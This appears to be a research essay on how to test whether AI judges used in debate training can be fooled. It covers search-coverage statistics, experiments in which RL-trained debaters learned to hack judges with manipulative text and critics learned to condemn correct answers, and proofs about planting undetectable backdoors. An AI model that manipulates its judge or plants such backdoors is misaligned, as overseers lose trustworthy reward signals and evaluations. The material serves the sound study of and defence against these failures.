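Without a proof of coverage, a tester can look for indirect evidence, such as a budget curve, which plots successes against the number of attempts. FinBERT's curve was still rising when the paraphrases ran out, so the search had stopped too early. After a failed search, the curve is flat at zero whether the first success would have come at attempt 1,000,001 or never. The tester can instead plot something that varies, such as the largest share of the judge's votes that any wrong argument has won so far. If that share rises from 10% to 30% between the thousandth attempt and the millionth, a longer search might well succeed. If it levels off, either the judge is robust to these arguments or the attacker has stopped producing new ones.

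Measures of variety can help separate these explanations. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* scores a search by how many of six threat categories it activates and how different its findings are from known attacks. *ProbeLLM* (2026) sorts the failures from an automated search into clusters. The number of clusters rose with the error rate across the target models, with a correlation of 0.86, and the paper concludes that the number of clusters is a meaningful sign of diversity. Part of this correlation may arise simply because a search that finds more failures has more to sort into clusters.

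Both scores are calculated from the failures a search finds. A failed search finds none, so the tester has to calculate them from the attempts instead. A low score is then more informative than a high one. If 90% of a million transcripts make the same appeal to authority, the search was narrow despite its size. If the transcripts fall into hundreds of clusters, the attacker varied its arguments, but the variation may not affect the judge's verdicts.

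A more demanding check withholds some known families of attack. Reedi and colleagues' prompt search began with seven families of persuasive strategy. A tester could start the search with only five and run it against a judge with planted weaknesses to the other two. If the search finds those weaknesses, it can go beyond the families it started with. If it doesn't, its failure to find weaknesses in the real judge is weak evidence about any style of argument that nobody supplied. Even a good result may overstate the search's ability to find new kinds of attack, because the withheld families, unlike undiscovered ones, are probably described in the attacking model's training data.

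### Counting species of argument

Software testers have a similar problem. A fuzzer is a tool that runs a program on enormous numbers of generated inputs to make it crash, and it can run for days without success. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. Here, a species is a path through the program's code. If n inputs have been run, and f₁ paths have appeared exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path is

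f₁ / n.

To see why, pick one of the n inputs at random and set it aside. Its path is missing from the remaining inputs only if that path appeared once, and the chance of picking such an input is f₁/n.

If undiscovered bugs can only be on new paths, this figure is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals a bug. In one of Böhme's examples, the estimate was 7 in a million after 12 hours of fuzzing and 0.8 in a million after a day. The tester can stop when the remaining risk is low enough.

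To apply this to a judge, a tester would sort the transcripts by type of argument. If a million transcripts contain 400 types, 30 of which appear only once, the chance that the next transcript is of a new type is about 30 in a million. This limits the chance of a successful attack only if every such attack would be of a new type. That holds if the judge treats all arguments of a type alike, but if changing one word can change the verdict, a successful attack may closely resemble many arguments that failed.

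The result also depends on how finely the tester sorts failures. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, sorted failures of AI coding agents into 538 categories. They also consider the extreme case in which every failure counts as a new kind, so the chance of seeing something new never falls, however long the test lasts. With only a few broad categories, a search would soon appear complete.

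Li and colleagues worked on a different weakness of such estimates. The usual confidence limits hold only if the tester fixes the number of trials in advance, but in practice testers watch the results and stop when they look good. The remedy is to imagine a gambler betting that the chance of a new failure is below some threshold, say 10%. In the simplest version, the gambler's money grows by a tenth after every session without a new failure and falls to a tenth of its value after a session with one. As long as the true chance is 10% or more, the odds never favour the gambler, who has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the original stake. Reaching that amount is therefore good evidence that the chance is now below 10%.

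With no failures, this takes 32 sessions. The exact calculation behind the rule of three requires 29, so being able to stop at any time adds three sessions. The relative increase almost disappears for much smaller thresholds. Real systems do fail during testing, so the full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times. On real coding sessions, it needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

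The method can also correct for test inputs that differ from those in real use. As with importance sampling, though, the tester has to know how likely each input is in real use relative to the test, and nobody knows this for the arguments of future debaters. Li and colleagues add that no method based on sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm from failures that are too rare to observe but could be arbitrarily severe.

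### When the search learns as it goes

Good–Turing assumes that every input comes from the same distribution, but the most effective fuzzers adapt. Greybox fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and generate variations on it, so they become more likely to find a particular bug as they run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the resulting error adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially underestimate the remaining risk. The fuzzer might have to run for orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated level of safety.

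The size and direction of the error depend on the estimator. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) tested three estimators on eight programs with a greybox fuzzer. One, which restarts its count after each discovery, gave estimates at least 100 times too low on every program and over 2,000 times too low on average. The other two generally gave estimates that were too high, typically by a factor of 10 to 100.

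Counting connected discoveries separately can make an estimate too high. In Lee and Böhme's illustration, the hundredth input enters a long, unexplored branch of a program and reveals about a thousand new pieces of code. The number of pieces seen only once, divided by the number of inputs, jumps to 10.21, but a probability can't exceed 1. They correct this by counting the inputs that contain something seen only once, which gives 3 out of 100. A tester should likewise count a transcript once even if it contains several unusual claims.

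An RL attacker adapts much as a greybox fuzzer does, so a Good–Turing estimate from its transcripts could be badly wrong. The attacker may try many types of argument early in training and later repeat one. Few types will then appear only once, so the estimated chance of seeing a new type will be close to zero. This would show that the attacker has stopped exploring, but it wouldn't be evidence that the judge is robust to the arguments the attacker neglects. Estimating that chance separately for each stage of training would at least reveal the change in the attacker's behavior.

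A fuzzer can't reach some code, however long it runs. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) note in *Reachable Coverage* that a fuzzer can't find bugs in that code, and that a fast way to determine exactly which code is reachable would solve the general problem of verifying software. Someone testing a judge is worse off, because nobody has a list of the possible types of argument, whereas a program's code at least provides a list of the parts a fuzzer might reach.

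### Two teams that find nothing

Ecologists also estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many fish in a second catch carry marks. Two independent teams attacking the same judge could do the same with its weaknesses. If they find a and b weaknesses, with c in common, the estimated total is

a × b / c.

Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses and the other 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain.

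If both teams find nothing, the formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0, which has no value. A common correction for small samples, (a + 1)(b + 1)/(c + 1) − 1, gives zero in this case, however long the teams searched. The method estimates how thorough each team is from the weaknesses that the other one found, so when neither finds any, it can't distinguish a sound judge from two poor searches.

The teams can get around this by searching an earlier, weaker version of the judge. If the figures above came from that version, the first team found 10 of the second team's 15 weaknesses, which suggests that it detects about two thirds of all weaknesses, and together the teams found 25 of an estimated 30. These rates roughly indicate how strongly the teams' failure against the current judge supports its robustness. They are probably too high, because both teams tend to find the same easy weaknesses, which makes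 the estimated total too low, and because developers tend to fix the easy ones first, which leaves harder ones in the new version.

Testing successive versions of a judge can also show how the difficulty of beating it is changing. Suppose the attacker needed 2,000 attempts to beat the first version and 80,000 to beat the second, but a million attempts fail against the third. If the difficulty had risen fortyfold again, the tester would expect the first success after about 3.2 million attempts. The tester should therefore expect a million attempts to fail against a judge that is improving steadily but is still vulnerable.

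If the developers made the current judge by training the old one to resist the 25 attacks that the teams found, some of the estimated five that both teams missed may still work. The teams have already missed these attacks once, so missing them again adds little evidence that they no longer work.

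## What debate-training experiments found when the search grew stronger

A developer who has tested a judge with little compute, using prompts or a few thousand samples, still has to decide whether the judge would remain reliable when a model is trained against it. In 2026, several groups optimised language models against frozen judges, some by choosing among samples and some by RL. They aimed to improve training, but their experiments also show what searches of different strengths find.

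### Choosing the best of 20 samples

Arcadia Alignment ran the weakest of these searches, using best-of-N on 28 questions. These were competitive programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, and theorems to prove in the proof checker Lean. The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its hidden reasoning turned off to save money. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, gave a one-word verdict on whether a solution was right. The group picked questions that Sonnet got right in at most 60% of attempts, which left room for improvement and for cheating.

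The method works backwards from the end of the debate. For each solution, the critic draws m critiques and keeps the one that most lowers the judge's probability of answering "yes". The solution's score is the average of that lowered probability over many such draws. The proposer then draws n solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. Because n and m are separate, the experimenters could strengthen either player alone.

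With no critic, raising the number of samples, n, from 1 to 20 led to judge hacking on the programming problems, meaning that the judge accepted more of the selected solutions while fewer of them were right. On the grid puzzles, the same selection with the same judge raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding an unoptimised critic reduced the hacking on the programming and Lean questions, where the judge accepted fewer solutions and more of the selected ones were right.

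Optimising the critic as well made almost no further difference to the proposer's accuracy on average. Arcadia Alignment doesn't consider this result conclusive, because strong selection from a pool of 50 critiques relies on only a few of them. That makes the estimates noisy, and the experiment could have missed a small effect. The effect also varied between questions. On five of the ten programming problems, a stronger critic helped because it could work out an input on which the wrong program failed. In one case, the judge gave a wrong program a 59% chance of being right after a weak critique and 0% after a strong one. On another problem, even the best critique contained no working counterexample, and optimising the critic made the proposer less accurate.

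The RL experiments contradicted two conclusions that a reader might draw from the earlier experiment: that critics don't need training, and that training them would do the judge little harm. The earlier experiment gives only indirect evidence for the second conclusion, because it measured the accuracy of the proposer's solutions, not how often critiques misled the judge.

### Training a proposer with no opponent

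In their 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues used a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the debater and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The debater started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

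In the baseline runs, Alice wrote solutions and no one criticised them. Her accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while her reward kept rising and the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient declined. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained one kind of manipulative text aimed at the judge, and by 60% almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In a blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues report that a single model trained this way learned to hack the judge in every set-up they tried.

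Kenton and colleagues also found a possible reason why RL is so good at fooling the judge. They repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems. A model rewarded for matching the reference answers did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones, as expected with so few examples, but this gap was smaller for the model that had to convince the judge. They suggest that a judge may make the same exploitable error on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. A debater trained on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could therefore learn to fool it everywhere, an advantage that best-of-N lacks.

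Two attempts to protect the judge without a critic made hacking worse. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, because its preferences depended on more than correctness. Making Alice write her solution in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy, and the hacking eventually became more severe than in the baseline.

### Debate with a word limit

With Bob as a trained critic, the judge's performance stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and remained close to that level. Training on the reference answers themselves gave a peak of 77.3%, so debate recovered

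(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 45%

of the gap between the baseline and training with perfect feedback. The two-point gain is small, and the published probability of 99.87% that debate is better treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes it too high. Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to the stability. On tasks without reference answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop the training at the right moment.

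The stability depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. But such a restriction may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error.

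Even with the limit, training changed Bob's behaviour in ways a prompted search would have missed. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end he rarely did. Kenton and colleagues found that, after training, he behaved the same way whether the prompt told him to confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against every solution. He also learned to quibble about the wording of problems. This sometimes won him a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority, so a test based on majority verdicts would have missed most of it.

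The choice of protocol mattered more when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. With no critic, the debater, Alice, hacked this judge quickly. Adding the critic, Bob, helped, but he now relied mainly on bluffing, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply to Bob had shown no benefit with the stronger judge, but here it raised final accuracy nearly to the level the stronger judge had reached in the shorter debate. The weaker judge's correlation with the truth started lower than the stronger judge's but declined at a similar rate. A search against a judge therefore tests the judge and the rules of the debate together, and changing the rules can invalidate the result.

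### When the critic wins too often

Kenton and colleagues contrast their runs with a concurrent experiment on an easier set of competition problems, in which the critic did hack the judge. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. One run of 100 training steps produced about 51,000 debates and cost roughly $250. The critic learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version of the debate, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same change happened more slowly when a copy of the debater acted as judge. These results come from a single random seed.

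The proposer's accuracy nevertheless kept rising. As Arcadia Alignment points out, a proposer can improve without the judge becoming more accurate, as long as the judge favours right answers on average. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones. A right solution then earns the proposer 0.5 more reward on average than a wrong one. If a dishonest critic lowers these rates to 50% and 10%, the judge rejects half of all right solutions, but a right solution still earns 0.4 more on average. If both rates fall almost to zero, as they would when the critic wins nearly every debate, the proposer has little to learn from.

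Alice's manipulation in the baseline runs produced false positives, which taught her to give wrong answers, whereas the critic's manipulation produced false negatives, which left the proposer with a weaker but still useful signal. A developer who cares only about the proposer's answers may be able to tolerate false negatives up to a point.

Experiments without training gave no hint of how critics would behave after RL. Elasky and colleagues prompted models to debate programming problems and grid puzzles, and compared the judge's verdicts with those it gave when only the proposer argued. In three of the five debater-judge pairs they tried, adding the critic cut the false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the false negative rate about the same. These critics could agree with the proposer, and they mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers, not by inventing flaws in right ones.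 When RL rewarded critics for winning, they learned to invent flaws in right answers.

In the other two pairs, debate made no difference. The critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges largely stopped checking solutions themselves when a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, one of these judges, gpt-oss-20b, had verified the solution in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, so a tester looking only at the verdicts would have missed this. A judge that repeats a critic's claims without checking them seems an easy target for a critic trained to bluff, though Elasky and colleagues didn't train one.

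Arcadia Alignment also found that rebuttals had no measurable effect on the judge's verdicts, but warned that this might not hold in training. Rebuttals did affect the verdicts of Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge. A static critic was enough in Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiment, but in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary RL runs, a frozen critic did no better than no critic at all.

### Hacks that appear late, or only in some runs

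RL can seem to have failed to find a judge's weaknesses long before it finds one. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes an RL run in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. For about 400 steps, the judge's marks for the model's answers to a separate set of factual questions stayed at their starting level. They then rose steeply until the judge was marking about 95% of the answers correct. Comparison with the reference answers showed that the model had learned to exploit the judge rather than answer correctly. The same model never did this with three other mixtures of training rewards, and neither did any of the other models in the comparison. Anyone who had stopped at step 300, or had chosen one of the other configurations, would have reported that the judge withstood the search.

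Results can also differ by chance between runs with the same configuration. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. Five runs differed only in their random seed. In three of them, the model's acceptance of its own answers rose by 16 to 21 percentage points with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, this didn't happen. A tester who had done only one of these runs would have had a 40% chance of missing the effect, and a tester who had done two would have had a 10% chance. Each run counts as one trial however many answers it contains, so with only five runs, the true rate of hacking could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

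These examples show that a useful report of a failed RL run would include the length of the run, the number of seeds and the configurations the testers tried. In these runs, the judges read single answers rather than debates, with no opponent to expose the tricks.

### Scorers that share the judge's weakness

Researchers found all of these hacks by comparing the judge's verdicts with the right answers. Requests such as creative writing have no reference answer, so the natural substitute is a stronger judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, which ran from 0 to 9. They then used RL to train small models against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold-standard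 judge score the results.

Some of the smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first. Models trained against them soon earned nearly the maximum score from the training judge while their gold-standard scores fell. Larger judges of this type delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it. Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem, because the two scores rose together. The gold-standard score increased slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply.

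Liu and colleagues then inspected 100 outputs from one of the most successful models, which they had trained from Llama 3.1 8B. In these examples, the model consistently avoided doing what the user asked and wrote text that misled the judge about the quality of its answer. They rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to warn about this behaviour, but the judge still failed to detect it. The outputs also fooled GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model not used in the training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred them to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

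The search found an attack that worked on both the smaller judge and the larger, gold-standard judge. A tester who used the gold-standard judge to confirm attacks would have recorded the search as a failure. Both judges gave high scores, so the smaller one would have appeared to make no mistakes.

Part of the explanation may be that the smaller judges had learned from the larger one's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on the scores alone, models optimised against those judges fooled them but not the gold-standard judge. Imitating the gold-standard judge more closely had therefore made the hacking harder to detect. But GPT-4.1's errors show that judges can share a weakness without one having learned from the other. A judge's accuracy on typical answers didn't predict how training against it would turn out. On a test set of such answers,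 a large judge that didn't reason agreed with the gold standard slightly more than a small one that did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet the two led to completely different outcomes in training.

Zhou measured how widely judges share such weaknesses, using mathematics problems with known answers. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B answered the problems and judged its own answers, and training made it more likely to write the kind of answer it accepted. To keep its accuracy low, Zhou didn't let it reason before answering. The search was far smaller than the one in the running example, with two rounds of 128 problems and four answers to each problem, or 1,024 answers. The share of answers that the judge accepted still rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou then showed the model's answers to judges that weren't used in the training.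 The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge became easier to fool, including those from other companies. A panel that accepts an answer only when models from all three families accept it was slightly stricter than Llama alone, but after training it still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Using the panel's verdict as the training reward made the problem worse, raising the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73% and that of a judge outside the panel from 56% to 85%. The model had learned to satisfy all three judges at once. These results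 are evidence against the proposal to protect debate with a diverse jury, at least when the jurors are small models and no critic points out the errors.

Zhou traced the judges' mistakes to seeing a plausible answer before working out their own. Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of these problems, yet it accepted 72% of wrong answers even when told to recompute the answer and check. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one in front of it, that rate fell to 1.2%. The remedy fails when the judge can't solve the problem, and in another of Zhou's experiments it made the smallest judge worse. Since debate is meant for questions that the judge can't answer alone, the remedy may not help the judge much. It could still help a tester who has no reference answers but does have a stronger model, which would solve the questions independently before scoring the transcripts.

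### Is the strength of the search responsible?

The results are mixed, and searches weaker than RL sometimes exposed a judge's flaws. Best-of-N was enough to hack Arcadia Alignment's judge on programming problems when there was no critic. Zhou also applied it to 120 programming problems, with a small model both writing and judging the solutions. As the number of candidates grew from 1 to 16, the gap between the share of selected programs that the judge accepted and the share that worked widened from 20 to 59 percentage points. In those cases, a weak search gave researchers the same warning as training. But the experiments call into question whether training is safe when a weak search finds nothing.

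Even there, the strength of the search is only one possible explanation, because the experiments also differed in other ways. Arcadia Alignment's judge answered with a single word, while Kenton and colleagues' judge reasoned at length and voted eight times. One group used programs, puzzles and formal proofs, and the other used competition mathematics. Arcadia Alignment's critic could not reason privately before writing, whereas Bob could. Kenton and colleagues point out that the concurrent experiment's debaters had almost mastered the problems before training began, which probably led the experimenters to limit how much the debaters could write. They don't attribute that experiment's different result to stronger optimisation.

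The choice of problems can hide hacking altogether. Let a be the share of answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and g the share of right answers that it rejects. Zhou shows that the judge's acceptance rate exceeds the true accuracy by

(1 − a)f − ag,

which can never be more than 1 − a. When Qwen3-4B could reason before answering, it got 84% of the problems right, and the gap after training was only 9 percentage points, compared with 74 when it couldn't reason. The judge had few wrong answers to accept. A search that lets the attacker answer freely on easy questions may therefore find little, however weak the judge is. Telling the attacker to defend wrong answers avoids this problem.

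A toy experiment with images comes closest to isolating the strength of the search. The judge is a small image classifier that sees only four of an image's 36 cells. A "consultant" sees the whole image, says what it shows and picks four cells to support this answer. How hard the consultant optimises is set by a quantilizer, a rule that ranks the 58,905 possible sets of four cells by how strongly they persuade the judge, then picks one at random from the top fraction q. When q is 1 the choice is completely random, and as q shrinks towards zero the consultant always uses the most persuasive cells.

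On all six sets of images, the consultant gave the right answer less often when it optimised fully than when it chose at random, by 3 to 23 percentage points. When an opponent picked half of the cells, the loss was at most about four points. On five of the six sets, the judge's own accuracy first rose, because well-chosen cells made the image easier to recognise, and began to fall only when the consultant was 78% to 95% of the way to full strength. A tester who used a moderately strong search would have concluded that the consultant was helping the judge. However, these judges were very simple, and the consultant could examine every possible choice of evidence, which no one can do with arguments.

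A similar experiment with language models would change only the search method, keeping the judge, questions, rules and attacker's starting weights the same. The tester would run prompting, prompt optimisation, best-of-N and RL with several seeds each, give every method the same number of calls to the judge, and then let the RL runs continue. The tester would use reference answers to identify wrong verdicts, count false positives and false negatives separately, and record minority votes. Running every search against both a fixed opponent and a trained one would show how much of the judge's apparent robustness came from the opponent.

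The tester would also have to repeat all this with many judges to learn how often RL succeeds after a weaker search has failed. Suppose best-of-N fails against 20 judges and RL then beats 12 of them. When best-of-N fails against another judge, a developer could estimate the chance that RL would succeed at about 60%, with a 95% interval of 36% to 81%. None of the experiments described here provides such an estimate.

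### Judges that stay accurate during training

Kenton and colleagues' debate runs are better evidence of robustness than a failed prompt search. RL is a stronger search, and the runs included a test of whether it could find a weakness in the judge. It could, since the same training method hacked the same judge when there was no critic. Few failed prompt searches come with such evidence.

Kenton and colleagues measured how often the judge errs on the arguments that trained debaters produce, which is what a developer relying on a safety case needs to know. For someone planning a training run with similar models, problems and rules, their result is close to a direct test of whether training will find an attack.

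There were only seven runs, three without a critic and four with one. If the critic made no difference and three of the seven runs would have hacked the judge anyway, the chance that these would be exactly the three without a critic is 1 in 35. That is reasonable evidence that the critic, or something else about the debate runs, protected the judge. But four stable runs can't establish that hacking is rare. By the calculation behind the rule of three, they are compatible with a hacking rate of up to 53%.

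The critic may explain only part of the difference, because Alice was also under less training pressure at each step than in the baseline. To keep debate training stable, Kenton and colleagues made each update to the model four times smaller and used only half of each batch to train Alice to write solutions. This may have delayed some of the hacking. They also adopted the word limits after seeing runs without them fail. That is a sensible way to develop a training method, but the stable runs therefore show what a tuned protocol can achieve rather than what debate does by default.

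Alice could also win by being right, so debate training was a less dedicated search for attacks than the one in the running example. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues told her to give wrong answers. She did at first, but with training she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly, and her accuracy peaked at about the usual level. They suspect this was the easier way to win. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants debate to produce honest answers, but it also means Alice may have had little reason to look for the judge's remaining weaknesses, especially on problems she could solve.

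Alice and Bob both seem to have stopped improving after about 40% of the training. When Kenton and colleagues made earlier and later versions of them play each other, the later versions no longer won consistently more often after that point. The plateau could mean that there was little left to exploit, or that the training method had stopped finding new strategies. Another of their experiments supports the second explanation for Bob. He learned to classify Alice's answers as right or wrong well when he was rewarded directly for doing so, but he improved only slowly when he was rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or because its verdict rarely changed.

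## Why attacks may exist that a search misses, and when they matter

Even when debaters stop improving, the judge may have weaknesses they never found. Computer scientists can prove that a weakness may be almost impossible to find, and their proofs show what kind of weakness this would be.

### One bad argument among M

Suppose a judge decides correctly after all but one of M possible arguments, and nothing in its other verdicts hints at which one is bad. The tester can only submit arguments and read the verdicts. If the bad argument is equally likely to be anywhere in the order the tester tries them, the average number of queries needed to find it is

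(1 + 2 + … + M) / M = (M + 1)/2,

or about M/2. A search that adapts to its results does no better, because every result before the first success is the same. After n different queries, the detection power is n/M.

For example, a judge might go wrong only when a transcript contains one particular 20-digit number. M is then about 10²⁰, and at a million queries a second the search would take about 1.6 million years on average. A search of a million transcripts would have a detection power of 10⁻¹⁴, so its failure would barely change the tester's beliefs. The search gets easier with more bad arguments. If k of them are scattered at random, finding the first takes (M + 1)/(k + 1) queries on average.

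The tester has to try all M arguments to be certain that none is bad. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this. If a method uses only a model's inputs and outputs and never wrongly declares the model safe, its worst-case number of queries is proportional to the number of permitted inputs, which grows exponentially with the length of the text.

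The calculation assumes that the judge's verdicts have no useful structure, but real judges' verdicts have a lot. If an argument wins three votes out of eight, a searcher can try similar arguments next, and one weakness often affects many related arguments. So the calculation shows that reading verdicts can't rule out a weakness if the verdicts give no clues to it, but it doesn't show that a judge's weaknesses are hard to find.

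### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

A judge that reacts to a 20-digit number has to store something about that number, but reading the judge's weights can still fail to reveal it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The classifier works normally, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application so that the classifier approves it. This hidden mechanism is called a backdoor.

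One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature check to the classifier, and a valid signature hidden in the input overrides the normal decision. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This is true even if the algorithm can read the altered classifier's weights, although someone reading them might notice the signature check.

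A different construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this works for two simple kinds of network.

| Backdoor | Models it works for | What the tester can examine without detecting it | Assumption |
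|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | Outputs for any inputs the tester chooses | One-way functions exist |
| Tampered random numbers, cosine network | Networks with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Tampered random numbers, ReLU network | Networks with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Sparse principal component analysis is hard |

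A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Lattice problems involve finding short distances in a grid of points with very many dimensions, and sparse principal component analysis involves finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many variables. "Efficient" means running time grows at most polynomially with problem size. Nobody has proved these assumptions. Cryptographers accept them largely because long efforts to solve the problems have failed, so this theorem about the limits of testing depends on failed searches too.

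The theorem also limits what a test could certify. Suppose some training method always produced judges on which no attack exists, and someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in those judges. No efficient test could distinguish a backdoored judge from the original, so any efficient test that certified the original would also certify the backdoored one.

But the theorem concerns what a malicious trainer could do. It doesn't show that ordinary training, where nobody chooses a secret key, produces such backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish their backdoors from naturally occurring adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that cause errors and that anyone might find and exploit. Their results for testers with full access don't cover deep networks, let alone language models, and they leave open whether those backdoors could survive further training. If developers trained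 a judge themselves with reasonable care, natural weaknesses are a more likely problem than planted backdoors.

How someone plants a backdoor also affects how well it can be hidden. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those labels teaches the model to recognise the trigger, anyone with as many labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training. If the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install the backdoor this way.

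Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger rose together. When the key was random enough to make the trigger cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance. The result is less useful after a failed search, because the defender needs labelled examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and a failed search provides none. It also doesn't apply to attackers who tamper with the random numbers or edit the weights directly.

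### What certificates can prove

A failed search does not prove that a judge has no weakness within a stated set of inputs unless the search covered every input in that set. A certificate does prove this, while a confirmed attack proves that the judge has a weakness.

Exact verification produces certificates by analyzing the whole set at once. In the usual approach, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, the verifier starts with the range of each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each later value. If every output in the final range gives the same verdict, the proof is complete. However, the ranges can become too wide. Suppose x and y each lie between −1 and 1. Then x + y and x − y each lie between −2 and 2, and a verifier that treats them as unrelated calculates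 that their sum lies between −4 and 4. But the sum is 2x, which lies between −2 and 2.

When the ranges are too wide to settle the question, an exact verifier splits the set into smaller parts and tries again until it finds a proof or a counterexample. For networks built from ReLU units, a common type, this problem is NP-complete, and the number of parts can grow exponentially. Memory also limits verification. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's experiments, a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units needed about 27 gigabytes on one graphics processor. They extended verification to several processors, but their examples are small networks and image classifiers, which are far simpler than a language model that reads a debate.

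Randomised smoothing works with larger models because it needs only their outputs. The judge reads many randomly altered copies of an argument, and the majority verdict counts. If each copy keeps s of the argument's n words and blanks out the rest, changing d words can affect at most this fraction of the copies:

1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s).

Suppose an argument has 100 words, each copy keeps 10 of them, and the judge is right on 95% of the copies. Changing five words affects at most 42% of the copies, so the judge is still right on at least 53% and the majority verdict can't change. With six changes, the guaranteed share falls below 50%. If each copy keeps 50 words instead, a single change can affect half of them, so the method guarantees nothing. The method therefore works well only if the judge can decide from a small part of the text, which seems unlikely for an argument whose steps depend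 on one another.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, fill the blanks with words of similar meaning so that the copies remain readable. They tested this on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, with 1,000 altered copies of each text. After removing the less informative words, they could certify the model's answer against changes to an average of 1.6 words in film reviews, 3.5 in news items and 1.2 in school mathematics problems. These results were better than those of the two earlier methods they compared. Smoothing can also take a lot of computation. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes it as the most scalable certification method but reports that it usually needs tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input.

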